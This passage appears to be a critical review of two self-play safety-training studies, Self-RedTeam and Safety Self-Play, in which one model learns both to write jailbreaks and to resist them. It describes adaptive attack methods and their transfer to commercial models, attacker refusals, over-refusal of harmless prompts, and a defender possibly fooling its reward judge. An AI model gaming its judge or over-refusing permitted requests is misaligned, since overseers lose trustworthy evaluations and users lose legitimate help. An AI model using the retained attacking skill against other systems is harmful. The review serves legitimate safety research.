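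It doesn't account for the whole lead. The percentage of harmless prompts a model answers, minus the percentage of harmful prompts it fails on, is a rough measure of how well it tells the two apart. For the abliterated Llama with fine-tuning, that gap is 56.6 points after self-play and 46.2 after defence-only training. The gap is also wider after self-play in the other four models, by between 5 and 12 points. The measure gives a wrongly refused question the same weight as a harmful answer, which a developer might not do.

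There is little sign that self-play makes models refuse more of the easier harmless prompts. XSTest has 250 safe questions that contain alarming words. The ordinary Llama answered 92.4% of them before training and 94.8% after self-play with fine-tuning, and all three Qwen models improved slightly. The abliterated Llama fell from 98.8% to 92.0%, but it fell almost as far, to 93.2%, with defence-only training, so practising attacks is unlikely to be the cause.

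Liu and colleagues also compared self-play with two defences that work on a model's internal activations. Latent adversarial training teaches a model to behave safely even when its activations are disturbed. On the ordinary Llama, it gave lower attack success than self-play on every set of harmful prompts where the two differed, but the model then answered only 0.4% of XSTest's safe questions. Circuit breakers, which disrupt the internal patterns behind harmful output, had almost no effect on the 7B Qwen. On the Llama, they did better than self-play against DAN (5.0% against 21.3%) and HarmBench's attacks (10.5% against 13.8%), with no loss on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality. Liu and colleagues say that self-play excels "across all metrics", which overstates the Llama results. Their better argument is that the same self-play settings worked on both model families.

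### Attacks that adapt to the model

Most of these tests use fixed lists of prompts, which aren't adapted to the weaknesses of the model being tested, so Liu and colleagues also used adaptive attacks. In PAIR, a second language model revises its prompt based on the target's replies. AutoDAN improves a set of prompts through a process modelled on genetic selection. X-Teaming differs most from the training game because it breaks a harmful request into innocent-looking questions and asks them over several turns, while Self-RedTeam's defender practised only on single prompts.

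For X-Teaming, the researchers made ten attack plans for each of 50 harmful behaviours from HarmBench and ran each plan for three turns. A behaviour seems to have counted as a success for the attacker if any of its plans worked, which makes the test severe. Self-play reduced the number of behaviours on which each model failed, from 38 to 21 for the ordinary Llama, 44 to 31 for the 3B Qwen, 38 to 33 for the 14B Qwen, and 44 to 40 for the 7B Qwen.

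None of the models became easier to attack in a setting it had not trained for, which is modest evidence against a leak. But the test had only 50 behaviours, so the two larger Qwen models' improvements of four and five behaviours could be chance. The earlier version compares each model only with its untrained self, so we can't tell from these results whether a defence-only model would have resisted attacks equally well. Even the best model failed on 42% of the behaviours, far short of the defender in the theorem, whose replies are safe for every possible prompt.

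### What happens to other abilities

Damage from the attacker's role could also appear in the model's ordinary work. The clearest losses are in following instructions and in open conversation, and defence-only training causes them too. The AlpacaEval win rates below allow for differences in length. IFEval checks whether a reply obeys instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit or a required keyword. The results for the abliterated Llama, in percent, were:

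| Version | AlpacaEval wins | IFEval prompts followed | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.2 | 73.8 | 62.4 | 36.0 |
| Defence only | 10.0 | 44.3 | 62.2 | 36.7 |
| Self-play | 10.5 | 40.9 | 62.4 | 36.6 |
| Defence only + fine-tuning | 14.6 | 58.4 | 62.3 | 36.0 |
| Self-play + fine-tuning | 16.3 | 59.2 | 62.3 | 35.7 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and TruthfulQA asks questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. Neither score changed by more than a point, and results on science questions and a set of reasoning tasks were nearly as stable. The drop in IFEval from 73.8% to about 59% is serious for a model meant to be useful, but defence-only training has almost the same effect, probably because the safety game does not reward following detailed instructions.

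Fine-tuning works better on Qwen. The 7B model won 35.0% of its AlpacaEval comparisons before training, 14.9% after self-play alone, and 35.8% after self-play with fine-tuning. But fine-tuning also made the model less safe, raising the attack success rate on WildJailbreak's disguised prompts from 33.4% to 48.4%. The largest Qwen showed a similar tradeoff, so with the current method a developer can have most of the safety gain or most of the conversational quality, but not both in full.

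### Could the defender have learned to fool the judge?

WildGuard set the rewards in training, and most of the safety tests that Liu and colleagues use come from the evaluation suite released with it. A defender could score well by learning to write harmful answers that WildGuard mislabels as harmless. This would be reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

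Liu and colleagues argue against this in the published version, which includes a comparison with a different judge in place of WildGuard. That comparison can expose mistakes that only WildGuard makes, but not mistakes that both judges share, and two classifiers trained for the same purpose may well share some.

Liu and colleagues' comparison with defence-only training gives another reason to doubt that judge errors explain self-play's lead. Both versions received rewards from WildGuard, so both could have exploited it. During training, the defence-only model refused when it should more often than the self-play model did, and Liu and colleagues attribute its worse results on later tests to overfitting to its fixed set of attacks. The results on benign prompts also limit how much fooling the judge could explain, because a model that had only learned to write bland, evasive text would have done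 badly on them.

### Safety Self-Play's defence results

Wang and colleagues report much lower attack success rates. They tested Safety Self-Play on Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B, Vicuna 7B (an older open chatbot) and Mistral 3 8B, from the French company Mistral. They used six jailbreak methods, including PAIR, the DAN prompts, and GCG, which searches for a string of characters to append to a request. They removed test goals that also appeared in training, and averaged three runs. Averaging their results over the six methods gives these attack success rates, in percent:

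| Starting model | No defence | Circuit breakers | Safety Self-Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.7 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.4 | 6.8 | 2.1 |
| Vicuna 7B | 81.3 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Mistral 3 8B | 74.9 | 8.1 | 5.3 |

The closest competitor was ACE-Safety, which also develops attacks and defences together and averaged 3.5% on the Qwen model and 6.9% on Vicuna. Safety Self-Play didn't always do best. For example, circuit breakers had lower rates against one adaptive attack on Qwen and Vicuna. The tables also contain an error. The same system's rate against that attack on Vicuna is 5.1% in the main results but 10.1% in a later table, while its other five figures for Vicuna match.

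If attack practice had seriously damaged the defender, rates this low would be surprising. But all six methods disguise or manipulate the request, so the results don't cover plain harmful requests, where such damage might be easier to see. Wang and colleagues also don't make clear whether they generated new attacks for each defended model or reused those made for the undefended one. Reused attacks would make any defence look stronger, though this would apply to all the trained defences in the table.

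The judge is a bigger weakness in Safety Self-Play than in Self-RedTeam because Wang and colleagues measure success with the same 1-to-5 scoring scheme that set the rewards. They cite earlier work that found such judges agree well with human experts, but the models in that work, unlike Safety Self-Play's defender, had not trained against the judge.

Safety Self-Play's reward never penalises over-refusal, so training could make a model refuse more harmless requests. On the harmless part of OR-Bench, the trained Qwen refused 25.3% of prompts, the Llama 24.6% and the Mistral 24.1%. These are the lowest rates among the five defences that Wang and colleagues compare on this test. ACE-Safety refused between 28.0% and 29.6%, and Self-Reminder, which only adds a safety instruction to the prompt, refused between 34.5% and 36.2%. But the comparison leaves out the untrained models, so we can't tell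 whether self-play made the models refuse more harmless prompts.

General abilities fell more than under Self-RedTeam. On MMLU, the Qwen model dropped from 79.5% to 72.6%, the Llama from 73.0% to 69.4%, and the Mistral from 83.1% to 75.2%. The Llama also lost 9 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. ACE-Safety led to similar losses on most of these tests. Wang and colleagues do not report a defence-only version of their own system, so we cannot tell whether the attacker's updates caused any of the loss. Self-RedTeam's defence-only runs suggest that it could have happened without them.

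### Why self-play's lead doesn't measure the effect of shared weights

Self-RedTeam's self-play version differs from its defence-only version in more than teaching the model to attack. Liu and colleagues calculate that it also has 50% more training samples, and its prompts change as the defender improves.

The self-play model and the baseline may even have trained on different kinds of prompt. Liu and colleagues describe the baseline's data as static attack datasets, but when discussing training time, they say that self-play's attacks add to "the static dataset". This suggests that the baseline may have trained on the seeds, which are plain requests. If so, only the self-play model trained on disguised requests, and a test made of disguised requests would favour it even if the attacks never adapted. A baseline trained on a large fixed set of disguised prompts would be a tougher comparison.

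All of these differences probably help the defender, so they could hide any harm from attack training. Suppose fresher and better-disguised prompts lowered the attack success rate by 25 points, and the attacker's updates to the shared weights raised it by 6. Liu and colleagues would then see a 19-point improvement, about what they found for the abliterated Llama. They would see the same improvement if the prompts lowered the rate by 15 points and attack practice lowered it by another 4 through useful transfer. Their comparison measures only the combined effect, so it can't show whether attack training helped or hurt.

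Researchers could isolate the effect of learning to attack by recording every attack from a self-play run, then training a second copy of the starting model only to answer those attacks, in the same order. Both copies would practise on the same prompts, but only the first would also learn to write them, so any large difference in safety would come from the attacker's updates. The later attacks would target weaknesses of the first copy that the second might not share, but this design would still match the prompts much more closely than the existing baseline does. Wang and colleagues instead compared one shared model with two separate ones, which tests sharing directly but lets the attacks differ.

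### What the safety tests leave out

Liu and colleagues say they ran the general capability tests with each model's default chat template, the standard layout that marks where the user's message begins and ends. They don't name a template for the safety tests. The settings for those tests leave room for a thinking process as well as an answer, and the software has to separate the two before passing the answer to a classifier. This implies that the tests used the defender's role prompt from training. If so, the safety scores show how the model behaves when given the prompt it practised defence with, and the tests didn't measure how well it would refuse if a company deployed it with an ordinary chat template.

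The versions without hidden reasoning offer some indirect reassurance. They trained in an ordinary chat format and gave the fewest harmful answers to WildJailbreak's disguised prompts in three of the five models. But they too seem to have been tested in the format they trained in, and the Llama versions refused so much that their low rates are hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues print a template for the attacker but not for the defender, so their defender may have been trained and tested on bare prompts. That would remove the mismatch for single messages, but it wouldn't show what the model does under an unusual system prompt.

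The classifier in Liu and colleagues' tests also reads only the first 512 tokens of each answer. It misses any harmful material that comes later, so a model that begins with a long preamble could look safer than it is. The same limit applies to all the versions, so it affects comparisons between them less than absolute rates.

Neither group tested for harmful behaviour other than answering harmful requests. The remaining tests cover knowledge, reasoning, coding, instruction-following and answer quality. A model that had picked up a general tendency from its attacking role might give manipulative advice to a user with an innocent question, or deceive someone in a task unrelated to safety, and none of these tests would detect it. TruthfulQA comes closest, and its scores didn't change, but it only measures whether a model can pick the true answer from a list. A model could do that as well as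 before and still mislead people in conversation.

### The test that would answer the question directly

Liu and colleagues have an attacker-only model, but none of their safety tables includes it. The direct test would be to run the defender's safety benchmarks on its saved weights, which would take far less computing than the training did.

Their attacker-only model may be a poor test of this, though, if it started from the abliterated Llama as their main runs did. That model already failed on 99.1% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts and 93.7% of the DAN prompts, so attack practice could hardly make it worse there. It has more room to get worse on WildGuardTest, where it failed on 47.8% of disguised prompts and 55.3% of plain ones before training. If attack practice made the model safer, that would be easy to detect, since it refused almost nothing to begin with.

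A better test of whether learning to attack makes a model a less safe responder would start with one that already refuses most harmful requests. The ordinary Llama gave harmful answers to only 6.3% of WildGuardTest's plain requests, and the largest Qwen to 2.2%, so even a small increase would be detectable with enough prompts. Researchers would need to test the model with both the defender's role prompt and the ordinary chat template, and also check how it responds to harmless requests.

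Researchers would also need a control, because further training of almost any kind can weaken a model's refusals. A suitable control would be a copy of the model trained for the same number of steps to rewrite harmless prompts into other harmless prompts. If the attacker-only model then gave more harmful answers than the control, the extra harmful answers would be due to role leakage. If it gave fewer, without refusing more harmless requests, practising attacks would have taught it something about defence.

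## Does refusal spread to the attacker, and does the attacking skill remain?

Refusal probably spreads from defender to attacker in some models, though no one has published a measurement confirming this. In Self-RedTeam, attackers that started from Llama sometimes declined to write attacks, while those that started from Qwen almost never did. Models trained in both roles largely keep their attacking skill. They still write varied attacks, and one wrote attacks that worked on models from several other developers.

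### How often the attacker refused

To measure refusals, Liu and colleagues sampled 3,000 to 5,000 attacks for each starting model from three checkpoints saved between training steps 100 and 200. They used another language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, to identify the refusals.

| Starting model | Refusals | Attacks sampled | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,144 | 4,527 | 25.27% |
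| Abliterated Llama 3.1 8B | 339 | 4,705 | 7.21% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3 | 3,121 | 0.10% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2 | 4,691 | 0.04% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5 | 4,698 | 0.11% |

The game's rewards discourage these refusals. When the attacker refuses, the defender receives a harmless remark and usually gives a harmless reply. The attacker then loses both the harm reward and the refusal reward. If the seed was harmful, it also loses the reward for a faithful rewrite and gets the lowest possible score. The ordinary Llama still refused a quarter of the time, so something in the model or its training was counteracting the attacker's reward.

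The defender also gets less practice when the attacker refuses. The attacker rewrites half of the seeds, so at a 25% refusal rate about one in eight of the defender's prompts is a refusal, which teaches it nothing about disguised requests. Liu and colleagues reply that the attacker exists only to strengthen the defender, and that the ordinary Llama still became much safer. That is a fair answer if only the defender matters, but the defender might have improved more if the attacker had never refused.

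### Two checkpoints that behaved differently

Liu and colleagues compare checkpoints 5 and 7, which used the same random seed to choose prompts. At step 200, checkpoint 5's attacker had begun to refuse, while checkpoint 7's completed every request. In one example, checkpoint 5's attacker looked for a good use of the skill described in the seed prompt in its hidden reasoning, but then declined to write the prompt. It also declined to rewrite a plain history question about the rise of the Khmer Rouge, so its refusals were not limited to harmful seed prompts.

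As a defender, checkpoint 5 was slightly more cautious than checkpoint 7. It gave harmful answers to 26.2% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts, compared with 33.2%, and answered 80.8% of the disguised harmless ones, compared with 84.4%. These differences could easily be chance. The averages over eight checkpoints were 24.0% and 80.6%, with ranges of about 8 and 7 points, so checkpoint 5 is close to typical as a defender. A single general tendency to refuse, like the number *a* in the toy model, would also produce this pattern by making the model more cautious in both roles.

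It is also unclear which model these checkpoints came from. Liu and colleagues label them as the ordinary Llama, but the averages they give exactly match their results for the abliterated Llama. The ordinary Llama's averages were 21.4% and 93.6%. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe a set of eight checkpoints that came from the abliterated model. The label matters because Liu and colleagues attribute the refusals to the starting model's strong safety training carrying over into the attacker's role, and abliteration had removed most of the effect of that training.

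The refusal rates also seem to conflict with a statement that refusal occurs "with a probability of <10% across checkpoints". Both could be true if fewer than one checkpoint in ten has a refusing attacker, while the 25.27% is a share of attacks. For example, if one of the three sampled checkpoints refused about 76% of the time and the others never did, the combined rate would be about 25%. This is possible but takes some luck. If fewer than a tenth of checkpoints refuse, the chance that a random three include at least one is below about 27%, and this would have had to happen for both Llama models.

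The statement could instead describe the share of attacks refused, averaged over checkpoints. It would then fit the abliterated model's 7.21%, and the averages suggest that Liu and colleagues were describing that model. This explanation seems likelier, but they publish only combined totals, and confirming it would require the refusal rate for each checkpoint.

### Did the attacker inherit refusal or learn it as defender?

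Liu and colleagues attribute the refusals to Llama 3.1 8B itself, which they say is known to refuse too much compared with Qwen. A model with ordinary safety training can be reluctant to attack before it has practised any defence. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), which uses separate attacker and defender models, first trains the attacker alone, and in that stage the attacker learns to overcome the refusals left from its earlier safety training. Wallace and colleagues avoided the problem by starting their attacker from a helpful-only model.

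But their own tests don't show that Llama refused more than Qwen before self-play. The ordinary Llama refused 86.4% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, while the three Qwen models refused between 87.9% and 93.0%. Llama also answered 92.4% of XSTest's safe questions, compared with 87.2% for the smallest Qwen. Llama may be unusually reluctant to write jailbreaks in particular, but none of these tests measures that.

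The abliterated Llama is harder to explain this way. It refused only 1.4% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts before training, yet as attacker it refused 7.21% of rewriting requests during training. As defender, it learned to refuse about 85% of the OR-Bench prompts, and this new tendency to refuse could have spread to its attacker role. This is the best evidence in either self-play study that something learned as defender reached the attacker.

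It is not conclusive, because abliteration left some refusals in place. Before training, the abliterated Llama refused 29.0% of XSTest's harmful prompts and scored 12.1% on StrongREJECT, another set of plain harmful requests. An attacker refusal rate of 7% could therefore come from the original safety training.

The fine-tuning examples are another possible source of refusals. In Liu and colleagues' diagram of how they made the examples, the ordinary Llama writes the replies. If they used the same replies for the abliterated Llama, fine-tuning would have taught it to imitate a model that refuses. The examples answer harmless prompts, and a filter removed wrongful refusals, so any effect would have to be indirect. Such an effect would help explain why fine-tuning made the abliterated Llama safer and the other models less safe. But Liu and colleagues don't state whether the runs they sampled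 for refusals included fine-tuning.

They also write that applying their method to the abliterated model reduces the refusal rate from 25.27% to 7.21%, and conclude that training partly corrects Llama's habit. But both rates were measured after self-play, on two models with different starting points. The difference probably comes from abliteration, and it doesn't show whether training raised or lowered either model's rate.

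### The baseline that would decide

The results lack a baseline for how often each model refused to write attacks before self-play, measured with the same role prompt, seeds and judge. If the abliterated Llama refused almost nothing before self-play, training created its refusals. If it already refused about 7%, the result can be explained without refusal spreading from the defender. For the ordinary Llama, a baseline above 25% would mean that self-play made the attacker more willing to write attacks, and a lower baseline would mean that it made the attacker less willing.

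Liu and colleagues do not report this baseline for any model. They did generate attacks with the untrained abliterated Llama to measure how varied the attacks were, so counting the refusals among them would have taken little extra work.

Even with that baseline, an increase in refusals might come from a part of training other than defence. Researchers could check by giving the attacker's role prompt to the models that Liu and colleagues trained only to defend. Those models were never rewarded for attacking, so if they refused to write attacks more often than before training, the increase would have come from the defender's updates (and from fine-tuning, in the versions that had it).

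The Qwen results don't depend on the baseline. The Qwen defenders also learned to refuse more, with the 7B model going from 87.9% to 96.8% on OR-Bench's toxic prompts, yet the Qwen attackers refused at most about one request in a thousand. So sharing weights doesn't always make refusal spread to the attacker. Whether it spreads seems to depend on the starting model, perhaps on how closely its refusals are tied to the particular request. After self-play without hidden reasoning, the Llama models also refused far more disguised harmless prompts than the Qwen models did, which suggests that the refusals Llama learns spread more easily to requests it shouldn't refuse.

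### How varied the attacks remain

An attacker that never refuses could still get worse at attacking. Liu and colleagues measured how varied the attacks were by using a model called SBERT to convert each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculating how far apart the lists were. Self-play attacks were 17.8% more varied than those of an attacker trained alone against a fixed defender.

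Most of that difference seems to come from the attacker-only model losing diversity. The abliterated Llama scored 0.832 for diversity before training and 0.866 after self-play, an increase of 4.1%. If the 17.8% figure uses the same scale, the attacker-only model scored about 0.73, well below its starting score.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether the attacks differed in method or only in subject. They took about 250 attacks from each system, written for the same seeds near the end of training, and had GPT-4o assign each one to its main tactic from a published list of 35. They then calculated an effective number of tactics:

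effective number = 2^H, where H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here *p* is the share of attacks that use a given tactic, and H is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the attacks are spread across tactics. Five equally common tactics would give an effective number of 5. The self-play attacker scored 4.6 and the attacker trained alone scored 1.9. The attacker trained alone embedded the request in a detailed story in 86.3% of its attacks, while the self-play attacker used its most common tactic in 29.8%. Self-play without fine-tuning scored about 4.2, so the fine-tuning examples don't explain the variety.

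Training against a fixed opponent puts little pressure on an attacker to change a tactic that works, so a narrow range of attacks doesn't necessarily mean that it lacks skill. In self-play, old tactics keep losing their advantage because the defender learns to resist them. Wallace and colleagues found, however, that training against many different defenders encouraged their attacker to look for each one's particular weaknesses instead of settling on one attack that worked on all of them. A single changing defender may therefore keep attacks varied in a 200-step run but not in a much larger one.

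### A mislabelled baseline for novelty

Liu and colleagues also claim that self-play attackers discover new strategies. Their evidence is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. A perplexity of 8 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about each next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. The untrained abliterated Llama had a perplexity of 24.74 on attacks from self-play with fine-tuning, compared with the paper's baseline of 8.62.

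The paper's main text gives the baseline perplexity of 8.62 as that of attacks from the attacker trained alone, but a table in the appendix gives it as that of the untrained base model. The table is probably right, because its row names the abliterated Llama and its other columns give differences from that model. If so, the paper has no perplexity figure for the attacker-only model and can't show that self-play produces more surprising attacks than attack training alone.

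The correction also weakens the claim of novelty. A model tends to assign low perplexity to its own writing, so almost any further training would raise the perplexity that the untrained model assigns to the attacks. Odd writing raises it too. Checkpoint 7 turned the question about the Khmer Rouge into one about a mysterious prophecy, which is more surprising but shows no particular skill at attack. The count of tactics is better evidence, although it depends on GPT-4o's judgement and doesn't measure whether the attacks work.

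### Why a falling win rate is not leakage

During self-play, the attacker in Self-RedTeam wins less and less often. That could mean a worse attacker or a better defender, and an invented example shows how misleading the curve can be. Suppose researchers saved the attacker and the defender early and late in training and tried every pairing, with these attack success rates:

| | Early defender | Late defender |
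|---|---|---|
| Early attacker | 60% | 10% |
| Late attacker | 80% | 25% |

Training only pits attackers against defenders from the same stage, so the recorded attack success would fall from 60% to 25% even though the late attacker does better than the early one against both defenders. If defence training had damaged the attacker, the late attacker's success against the early defender would fall below 60%, and counting its refusals would show how much of the drop came from declining to attack.

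Liu and colleagues don't publish a grid like this or test their finished attacker on other companies' models. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compares Self-RedTeam's attackers with attackers that had their own small sets of trainable weights, added to a frozen base model. The attackers with separate weights had success rates about 10% higher when each system's attackers faced the other's defenders, and about 15% higher against the same untrained Qwen models. Self-RedTeam's Qwen attackers hardly ever refuse, so their lower success rates probably come from weaker attacks. But the two systems differ in more than whether the roles share weights, so sharing may not be the whole cause.

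### Do the attacks work on other models?

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with Safety Self-Play, then used it to write attacks on other models for harmful goals from HarmBench. The table compares the model's success rates, in percent, with those of two other automated attackers. Jailbreak-R1 is a model trained specifically to attack, with an added reward for variety, and AutoDAN-Turbo builds up its own collection of strategies.

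| Target model | Safety Self-Play | Jailbreak-R1 | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 83.5 | 85.0 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.5 | 83.0 | 77.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.5 | 54.0 | 30.5 |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 57.5 | 44.5 |
| Claude 3.5 | 31.5 | 32.0 | 21.0 |
| Gemini | 44.0 | 43.0 | 26.5 |

The attack success rates of Safety Self-Play and Jailbreak-R1 never differ by more than 1.5 points. Every rate is a multiple of half a point, which suggests a test of about 200 goals, so 1.5 points would be three goals. The two systems have nearly the same diversity scores, even though Safety Self-Play has no reward for variety. A model that spent part of its training learning to refuse can therefore attack about as well as one trained only to attack. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 date from 2024, so these rates don't show how well the attacker would do against current models. Wang and colleagues call the Gemini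 model Gemini 3.0 fast in the text but Gemini 2.0 in the table.

They do not report how well the same Qwen model attacked before self-play. Their attacker prompt includes a worked example and an instruction to plan a strategy first, so the model might already have been a capable attacker before self-play. The results show that the model is a strong attacker after joint training, but not whether the training made it better or worse.

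### Whether one checkpoint has both skills

To show that the two skills coexist, researchers need to test both on the same saved weights. Wang and colleagues report that the trained Qwen2.5 7B gave harmful answers to about 2% of attacks, and that an attacker trained by self-play from the same starting model had the success rates above. They don't state that the attacker and defender came from the same run or checkpoint. Using one model for both would be natural, but they could have chosen the best attacker and the best defender separately, or even trained the two with different values of λ, the weight on the attacker's reward.

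In Self-RedTeam, the attack and defence measurements come from about the same stage of training. Liu and colleagues took the attacks for the tactic count from steps 190 to 200, and training stopped at step 200. For the abliterated Llama, however, the defence scores are averages over eight checkpoints, and no single checkpoint has both a defence score and a success rate for its attacks against an independent model. Checkpoint 7 comes closest. It has defence scores and completed all its rewriting requests, but completing a request doesn't mean the resulting attack would work.

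One set of weights can therefore probably both attack and defend well, but this has not been established. Wang and colleagues could settle the question for their system by running both tests on one checkpoint and publishing both scores.

### The attacker remains in the finished model

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that releasing the defender also releases any attacking skill it retains, and they warn that people could use its attacks against less secure models. Wang and colleagues don't list this risk among their method's limitations, even though their results suggest that such a model could attack other companies' products.

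The safeguards that Liu and colleagues propose work better for a hosted model than for one people can download. They recommend adding a classifier to the protective system prompt because the prompt alone can't be relied on against skilled jailbreaks. A company that runs the model on its own servers controls both, but someone who downloads the weights can leave them out. The only safeguard left is then the agreement people must accept before downloading, which works only if they keep to it.

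*Model Card for Self-RedTeam-Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct* describes a released checkpoint that can act as attacker or defender. Users must share their contact information and accept conditions to download it. The attacker trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused only 0.04% of the time in the sampled checkpoints, so its own refusals would offer almost no protection. The conditions cover only the copies that Liu and colleagues distribute. *SafeSelfPlay checkpoints*, by xudongwu, offers a separate reproduction trained for 200 steps with the public Self-RedTeam code.

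Developers could also try to remove the attacker before release, for example by training the model to refuse the attacker's role prompt. Liu and colleagues don't test this, and other wording might still bring out the skill. Removal is much simpler in a system like La Malfa and colleagues', which keeps the attacker's training in a separate set of added weights, because the developer can release the defender's weights and withhold the attacker's.

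## Does one shared model do better or worse than two separate models?

The most direct comparison favours the shared model. Wang and colleagues trained Safety Self-Play with a single model in both roles and with a separate model for each, and the single model gave harmful answers less often against every attack they tried. But they publish little about the two-model version, so the result doesn't establish that sharing weights made the defender safer. Other groups have chosen separate weights, and OpenAI's experiments point to a weakness in training an attacker against only one opponent, as usually happens when a model plays itself.

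### Safety Self-Play with one model and with two

The comparison is an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to find out what it contributes. Wang and colleagues ran three. In the first, they split the attacker and defender into two models that still play each other and learn at the same time. In another, they kept the single model but removed its store of past failures. In the last, they kept the store but chose items from it at random instead of by priority. Averaging over the six jailbreak methods gives these attack success rates, in percent:

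| Base model | Two models | One model, no store | One model, random choice from store | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.2 | 5.1 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Vicuna 7B | 11.3 | 9.4 | 8.4 | 6.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.9 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| Mistral 3 8B | 8.0 | 6.5 | 5.6 | 5.3 |

The full system failed less often than the two-model version in all 24 pairings of a base model with an attack. The two-model version failed about three times as often on Qwen and Llama, and about one and a half times as often on Mistral. It was still a fairly strong defence, and on average it failed less often than circuit breakers on both Qwen and Llama.

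The full system's Vicuna average uses the ablation table's figure of 10.1% for one adaptive attack, SAA. The main results give 5.1% for that attack, which would lower the average to 5.7%. The two-model version's rate against SAA is 14.6%, so the shared model does better with either figure.

Sharing the weights also seems to matter more than the store of failures. The single model without the store did better than the two-model version in all 24 pairings, even though the two-model version presumably still had the store.

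The ablation of the priority rule is a reason to be cautious about all of these numbers. At first the rule works through the store almost evenly, so choosing at random should change little. Yet random choice raised the average rate from 2.0% to 4.2% on Qwen and from 2.1% to 4.0% on Llama. Either the training is very sensitive to details or the results vary a lot between runs. Either way, a 4-point gap between one model and two is weaker evidence than it looks.

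On Mistral, random choice did about as well as the priority rule on average and slightly better against three of the six attacks. Wang and colleagues claim that the full system always has the lowest rate, which is wrong for those three attacks and for one on Vicuna. They average three runs and set a threshold for statistical significance, but don't publish the spread between runs or the test result for each comparison.

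### What the two versions had in common

Wang and colleagues describe the two-model version in two sentences in an appendix. They don't say which weights the separate attacker started from, how large it was, or how many updates each model received.

These details matter because the two versions can be matched in several ways. In each round, the shared model learns from an attack and an answer, while each separate model learns from only one of them. If both versions play the same number of rounds, their defenders practise on equally many attacks, but only the shared model also learns from writing them, so this is a sensible way to test whether writing attacks helps with defence. If each separate model instead learns from as many texts as the shared model does, the two-model version must play twice as many rounds, and its defender sees twice as many attacks.

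Researchers could also fix the total number of weights, making each separate model half the size of the shared one. That would probably favour sharing, because larger models gave fewer harmful answers after Self-RedTeam training. Liu and colleagues report that the Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 53.9%, 48.9% and 37.2% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts. The comparison would be fair for a laboratory short of memory, although the larger, shared defender would also cost more to run after training.

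The ablation covers only attack success. Wang and colleagues report over-refusal for the full system but not for the two-model version. Part of the shared model's lead could therefore come from refusing more harmless requests.

If the shared model's lead is real, one possible reason is that learning to write disguised requests helps a model recognise them. Another is that the shared attacker was a better-matched opponent. A separate attacker that wins nearly every round leaves the defender with few safe answers to reinforce. When the roles share weights, some of the defender's tendency to refuse may spread to the attacker and weaken it, as seems to have happened in Llama models, and this could keep the contest more even. Reward curves for the two-model version would help test this second explanation, but Wang and colleagues show curves only for training with and without the store.

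The toy model of the two roles predicts that a shared model and a separate defender will comply equally often when given the defender's role prompt. Suppose the separate defender has the same two numbers, *a* and *b*, and training pushes its compliance down with strength 1 for ten steps of size 0.1. It ends with *a* at −1 and *b* at 1, and complies with harmful requests 12% of the time, the same as the shared model. On a prompt that resembles neither role's instructions, the separate defender complies 27% of the time and the shared model 50%, because the attacker's updates to the shared model have cancelled the general fall in willingness to comply.

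The toy model therefore can't explain the lead that Wang and colleagues found. That lead must come from something the toy model leaves out, such as an overlap between the skills of attack and defence, or a difference in the attacks themselves. The toy model also suggests that a separate defender could be safer on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, and six standard jailbreak methods may not include any such prompts.

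### Memory and blind spots

Liu and colleagues do not report a two-model version of Self-RedTeam, so their reasons for using one model (to save memory and to expose the model's own blind spots) are design reasons rather than findings.

By a rough calculation, two separate models with 8 billion weights each would not fit in the memory of the processors that Liu and colleagues used, if each processor had to hold everything needed for training. One such model takes up 16 gigabytes if each weight uses two bytes. Training it with a common optimiser such as Adam also requires a gradient and two running averages for every weight, which brings the total to 64 gigabytes. A copy for generating text adds 16, and a judge with 7 billion weights adds 14, for a total of 94 of the 141 gigabytes available on each processor. A second model would add another 80, bringing the total to 174.

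Liu and colleagues already save memory by moving parts of the system on and off the processors in turn, and a second model would require more of this swapping. Apart from that, it might not make training much slower, because two models would write and learn from the same number of texts as the shared model. Liu and colleagues compare self-play's running time only with that of defence-only training, so they don't measure this difference.

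La Malfa and colleagues separate the roles without storing two full models by using small sets of added weights. Liu and colleagues instead train all the weights, which they present as an advance over earlier multi-agent work that used small added weights. They also call methods that use added weights brittle when moved from one model family to another, but they base this on latent adversarial training and circuit breakers, so it may not apply to self-play.

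The argument about blind spots depends on the attacker and defender starting out identical, and Wang and colleagues make a similar argument against earlier systems with separate roles. But two separate models also start out identical if they are copies of the same model. For example, Wallace and colleagues started the final version of GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, which was also one of the defenders it trained against.

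When one model plays both roles, the attacker and defender stay identical throughout training. This would help the attacker if writing a good disguise drew on the same knowledge as seeing through one. That isn't obvious, because a model that fails to recognise a disguised request may also be unable to predict that the disguise would work on it. Researchers could check by having a shared attacker and a separate one attack the same frozen defender, taken from the shared run. If the shared attacker won more often, it would have some special access to its own weaknesses.

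GPT-Red instead finds weaknesses by experiment. Before it submits a final attack, it can send drafts to the defender and see the responses, often with the probabilities of their words and comments from judge models. Wallace and colleagues tested whether this kind of feedback helps, using an attacker that received no further training. With the same number of queries, the attacker succeeded more often when it revised its attacks based on earlier replies than when it made independent attempts. The attacker in Self-RedTeam gets one attempt per seed and sees no reply, so it learns about the defender only through its reward. Starting from the same weights as the defender may therefore help it more than it would help GPT-Red.

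### Systems that keep the weights apart

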